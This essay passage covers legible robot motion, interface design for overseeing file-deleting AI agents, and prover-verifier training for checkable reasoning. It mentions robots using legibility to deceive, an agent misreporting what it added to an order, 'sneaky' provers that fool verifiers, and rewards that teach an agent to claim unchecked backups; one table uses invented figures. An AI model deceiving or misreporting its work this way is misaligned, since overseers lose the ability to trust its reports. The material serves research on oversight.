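The researchers score a whole movement by averaging the probability of the correct goal over its duration, giving more weight to the early part. A program that searches for high-scoring paths starts with the straight reach and gradually bends it away from the other object. Animators would call this exaggeration, although the program was given no animation principles. Bending doesn't always help, though. If three cups stand in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, because a bend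 to either side suggests a different cup.

### What observers made of the motion

*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) describes an experiment in which 432 people recruited online watched slowed-down videos of a dot, the two-armed robot HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects. Some stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal. On a score that rewarded early correct answers, the legible paths averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. The difference between the paths explained only about 2 percent of the variation in scores.

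The other participants first drew the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. The straight path matched better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people what they expected of HERB, they got five different answers. One thought its hand was too big to pass the other object, another that it would move one joint at a time, and a third that it would grasp the bottle from above. The formula depends on what observers consider efficient, and people don't agree on that for an unfamiliar machine.

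Exaggeration also stops helping beyond a certain point. In a second experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013, *Generating Legible Motion*) found that legibility rose as they let the robot's path depart further from the expected one, then leveled off. In a follow-up, they showed 90 people the first half of a movement. Those who saw the most exaggerated path were less confident about the goal than those who saw a moderate one, and more inclined to think that the robot was heading for neither object. The formula can't produce that answer because it covers only the goals on its list. They therefore limit how far the path may depart from the expected one.

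In these experiments the robot was going where its path suggested, but the mathematics doesn't require that. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports that legible and predictable motion improved performance and trust when people worked with a physical robot, then extends the same method to deception. A robot that can calculate which path will make people think it is going for the green cup can take that path to the red one.

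### Robots that seem to think first

While a robot is still planning its movement, observers have no path to interpret. Takayama, Dooley and Ju (2011) point out in *Expressing Thought* that even robotics researchers sometimes mistake a planning robot for an idle one, and have narrowly avoided being hit by its arm. They tested whether animators' methods could help. Dooley, an animator at Pixar, made clips of a robot opening a door, delivering a drink, showing someone into a room and asking for help with its power plug. In some clips the robot showed forethought before acting, such as by looking over the door handle and scratching its head.

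The 273 viewers said what they thought the robot was trying to do and how confident they were. Forethought raised their average confidence from 5.20 to 5.69 on a seven-point scale but didn't make them significantly more accurate. Accuracy depended much more on the task, with viewers right 84 percent of the time about the door and 29 percent about showing someone in. The researchers counted an answer as right if it contained one of two chosen verbs, such as "direct" or "greet," so they probably marked some good answers wrong. Even so, the result is a warning to designers, because a signal that makes people more confident without making them more accurate can be worse than no signal.

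Viewers also saw how the robot behaved after the task. They rated its intelligence and competence at 4.72 if it reacted to the outcome, with happiness or disappointment, and 3.86 if it didn't. Succeeding at the task made almost exactly the same difference. If a robot slumps in disappointment because it has detected a failure, the person can tell that the drink didn't arrive. A slump that is only part of the animation makes the robot look smarter but doesn't help the person know what happened.

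*Animation Techniques in Human-Robot Interaction User Studies* (2018) reviews 27 articles and concludes, more optimistically, that such techniques help people understand what a robot intends. But as with game characters, it matters whether a study measured people's impressions or their predictions.

### An agent that is about to delete files

Designers of a software agent have to decide what to show, because the agent can do thousands of things and its work is mostly invisible. A robot in front of two cups has two likely goals, and people can see its arm move. Suppose the designers want to prevent the accident with the budget. A user asks the agent to free up space by removing old versions of her files. It finds 12, and all but one have copies elsewhere. The current display shows "Cleaning up your files…" until the agent has finished.

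The designers begin by listing what the user must know to step in. She needs to know which files the agent will delete, whether each has another copy, whether she can undo the deletion, and whether the agent is waiting for her. She also needs to know any assumption that affects the result, for example that every file with an earlier date and a similar name is an old version. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) show how easily people miss assumptions in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They asked 12 employees of a large technology company to have an agent work out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six runs the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those users noticed.

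Next, the designers connect each item to whatever determines the agent's action. The list of files should come from the delete command itself, so that the two can't differ. "No other copy" should come from a search that the computer runs just before deleting. If the language model writes these lines from its own account of what it has done, they may be wrong. In the same study, an agent logged that it had added three items to a food order, and the user believed it, but the order contained only two. The designers can test their display by adding a thirteenth file to the command and checking whether it appears on the screen.

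The warning also has to come early enough for the user to respond, just as the wind-up of an enemy's attack gives a player time to react. If she is working in another window, she might need 20 seconds to notice the warning, 5 to switch windows, 15 to read the list and 10 to decide, so a ten-second countdown would be too short. Even a ten-minute countdown could run out while she is at lunch. The agent should therefore wait for her approval or move the files to a folder from which she can restore them.

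An agent that waited for approval before every action would be pointless, and agents sometimes correct their own mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (2026) collects 1,403 errors from 1,259 agent runs and marks when each error began, when an observer could have recognized it, and whether the agent recovered by itself. An agent that types a word into the wrong box can delete it, so a user gains little by interrupting at once. An agent that destroys the only copy of a file can't restore it, so the user has to be warned before the error happens.

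The display must also differ from those the agent shows before other actions. This follows from the formula for the robot's hand. The agent shows "Cleaning up your files…" whether it is about to archive, compress or delete something, so the message is equally likely in each case. If the user thought there was a 10 percent chance of permanent deletion before reading it, she should still think so afterward. The agent shows "Permanently deleting 12 files" only before permanent deletion, so that message tells her which action is coming.

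Finally, the display should show what the agent couldn't do. If the backup drive is disconnected, the line should read "Couldn't check the backup drive," because a user will take a blank space to mean all is well. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study asked for this kind of information, and one preferred a design because it showed what the agent "seemed to be unable to find." The agent can also ask about what it doesn't know. Participants liked such questions, especially if the agent saved them for a single interruption.

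### Asking newcomers what happens next

The designers already know what the display means, so they have to test it on people who don't. They recruit 40 newcomers and show half the old display and half the new one. Each person sees four moments from the same recorded runs for 15 seconds each, and then picks what the agent will do next from four options. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time. All the results here are invented.

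| What the agent does next | Correct with old display | Correct with new display |
|---|---|---|
| Moves files to an archive | 15 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Deletes files that have other copies | 11 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Deletes the last copy of a file | 3 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Waits for the user | 9 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| **All four** | **48%** | **88%** |

The designers also ask people how sure they are, on a seven-point scale. The average rises only from 5.4 to 5.8, because people who saw the old display were already fairly sure of their wrong answers. If the designers had measured only confidence, they would have concluded the old display was nearly as good.

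The third row matters most. Four people in 20 still don't realize that the agent is about to destroy the last copy of a file, and no company should accept that rate for a loss nobody can undo. Changing the agent so that it never deletes a last copy without approval would be safer than making the warning bigger. The designers could then repeat the test with the backup drive disconnected, to see whether people understand that "Couldn't check" doesn't mean "safe."

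### What happens when people supervise real agents

Researchers have only recently started to study how people follow agents that operate a computer. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) notes that most work on these agents has tried to improve their performance, leaving the user's experience underexplored.

In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave thirty participants arithmetic to do while an agent copied scores into a spreadsheet. They had the agent make two mistakes in every column of 16 scores. In one condition, participants had an ordinary chat window. In another, they also had a small window that described the agent's progress but never changed color. The third condition used the researchers' own system, Sidekick, whose small window turned from green to yellow, orange and red as the agent ran into trouble. Sidekick also gave participants a spoken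 and visual summary when they returned to the agent.

| | Chat only | Text in a small window | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average spreadsheet errors | 2.51 | 2.32 | 1.31 |
| Average switches between tasks | 13.3 | 11.7 | 12.5 |

Sidekick roughly halved the errors, and participants didn't switch tasks or watch the agent significantly more. The window that never changed color helped little, and one participant said that it "made it seem everything was fine." Total scores, which included the arithmetic, were higher with Sidekick than with plain chat, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and some people found Sidekick distracting.

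Most participants praised the colors, but it is less clear how much they helped with the planted mistakes. A second AI model compared the screen before and after each action and judged whether the action had worked. The window turned yellow after more than three errors in a row, and after more than eight it turned red and paused the agent. Two isolated wrong scores wouldn't normally trigger yellow, so the summaries may have done more to reveal them. Green meant only that the second model hadn't detected more than three errors in a row, so a user who took it to mean that the scores were correct could fail the wrong student.

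Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied people who return after an agent has finished and must decide whether its answer is right. In their second study, participants caught 39 percent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants used the two designs on different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this reasoning, because "visit the museum's site, find the prices, add them up" is a sensible plan even if the agent read the wrong price.

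The researchers then built the requirements and assumptions into a full interface and tested it on 12 new people. Participants took 230 seconds on average to correctly reject a wrong answer, compared with 271 with the original interface. But overall accuracy rose only from 73 to 77 percent, or two more correct judgments out of 48. Participants who wrongly accepted an answer were more confident in it with the new interface, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the original.

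The green check marks beside the requirements may be partly to blame. The researchers wrote the interface's notes by hand and followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a check mark even when the agent wrongly reported meeting it. This was a fair imitation of a system that reports on itself. The check marks were easy to read and accurately showed what the agent had reported, but users took them to mean that the requirements had been met. The study had 12 participants, who could also look up the answers themselves, so it can't rule out that the interface helped more than it seemed to.

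A display that shows users when to step in can't help much if the agent can't accept a correction or loses track of the task afterward. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) introduces a test in which users interrupt agents during long web tasks. It cites earlier work by Wu and colleagues, who found that reasoning models did much worse when users interrupted them or changed the problem partway through.

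### When training rewards clarity

Designers can use ordinary code to connect a list of files to a delete command, but they can't use it to connect a language model's explanation of why it considers a file old to the model's actual reasons, because the model writes the explanation itself. Developers can train the model to write clearer explanations, but it learns whatever earns the reward, which may include explanations that seem clear but aren't true.

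In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI first rewarded a model only for correct answers to grade-school math problems. The model became good at them, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

The researchers then turned the training into a game. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on the latest sneaky solutions. Over several rounds, people got better at checking the helpful solutions, although the prover had trained only against a small model. The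 sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch, but this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

The sneaky role is meant to keep the verifier from accepting solutions that only look correct. To test this, the researchers also trained some provers solely to score well with the verifier. They counted an attack as successful if it drove the prover's accuracy below 20 percent. Verifiers a thousandth the size of the prover remained vulnerable to this attack until the fourth round. A model can therefore learn to write solutions that pass a checker but are mostly wrong.

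Kirchner and colleagues call a solution "legible" if a reader can spot any mistakes in it, regardless of how the model arrived at it. That is enough for checking whether a sum is right, but not for learning why an agent chose a file.

Training for readability also made the model less accurate, a loss the researchers called a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the readable model solved about 60 percent of the problems, while the one trained only to be correct solved 80 percent. Kim and Lee avoid this loss by using two models. A solver finds the answer, and a translator rewrites the solution so that it is easy to check. In their experiments with small models, the solver got 57.0 percent right and the translated solutions 56.9 percent, while a single model trained with roughly Kirchner and colleagues' method got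 22.3 percent.

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it reaches the same answer as the solver, and 99.8 percent of the translations did. This is a much weaker test than requiring the translation to show how the solver reached that answer. If the solver made a lucky guess and the translator wrote a neat proof in its place, the translation would still count as faithful. Kim and Lee also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

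### Rewarding faithful explanations

Developers might instead reward a model for reasoning that affects its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that rewarding correct answers alone doesn't ensure such reasoning, even when accuracy improves. It proposes measuring how much the answer depends on the written reasoning and whether that reasoning is sufficient to reach the answer. Adding both measures to the reward improved the reasoning, and so did training on a small set of examples written by experts.

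Faithful reasoning may also be easier to read. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that training for faithfulness raised readability scores by an average of 1.5 points, while training only for correct answers lowered them by 2.1. But another AI model gave these scores, so they are weak evidence of how readable people would find the reasoning.

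A reward for faithfulness can also fail. *Why2Speak* (2026) rewarded a model when disturbing its written reasoning changed its decision, and the model became no more faithful. According to the paper, a model can earn this reward by depending on the presence of some reasoning, whatever its content. The same fault could occur in a game if a guard's program waits for his shout to finish before he moves. Deleting the sound file would change what he does, so his words would seem to matter, but he would do the same thing after shouting any other words. To detect this, researchers have to replace the reasoning with meaningless filler and check whether the decision changes.

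In the same project, repeating one kind of training with three different random starting points changed the results more than switching to a different reward did. A company that trains one model with a new reward and sees an improvement may therefore just have been lucky.

Rewards based on people's impressions are even riskier. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, warns that scoring the reasoning and the answer together encourages fluent, confident rationalizations over honest accounts. Suppose the file agent's makers reward it for how clear users find its messages. Users give "I've checked that every file has a backup" an average of 4.8 out of 5, and "I couldn't check the backup drive" 3.9 (invented figures). The agent will learn to write the first message whether or not it has checked anything.

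It would be better to reward the agent when users correctly predict what will happen to their files. If a message persuades them that a file is safe and the file then disappears, the agent gets no reward. But the agent could also earn this reward by doing whatever users already expect, even when something else would be better for them. Users can also predict correctly from a false explanation. The agent might say it is deleting a file because the file is out of date, when it chose the file only because the name contains the letters "old." The user would correctly predict the deletion and could still stop it, but she wouldn't know that the agent will later choose a current file called "household budget" for the same reason.
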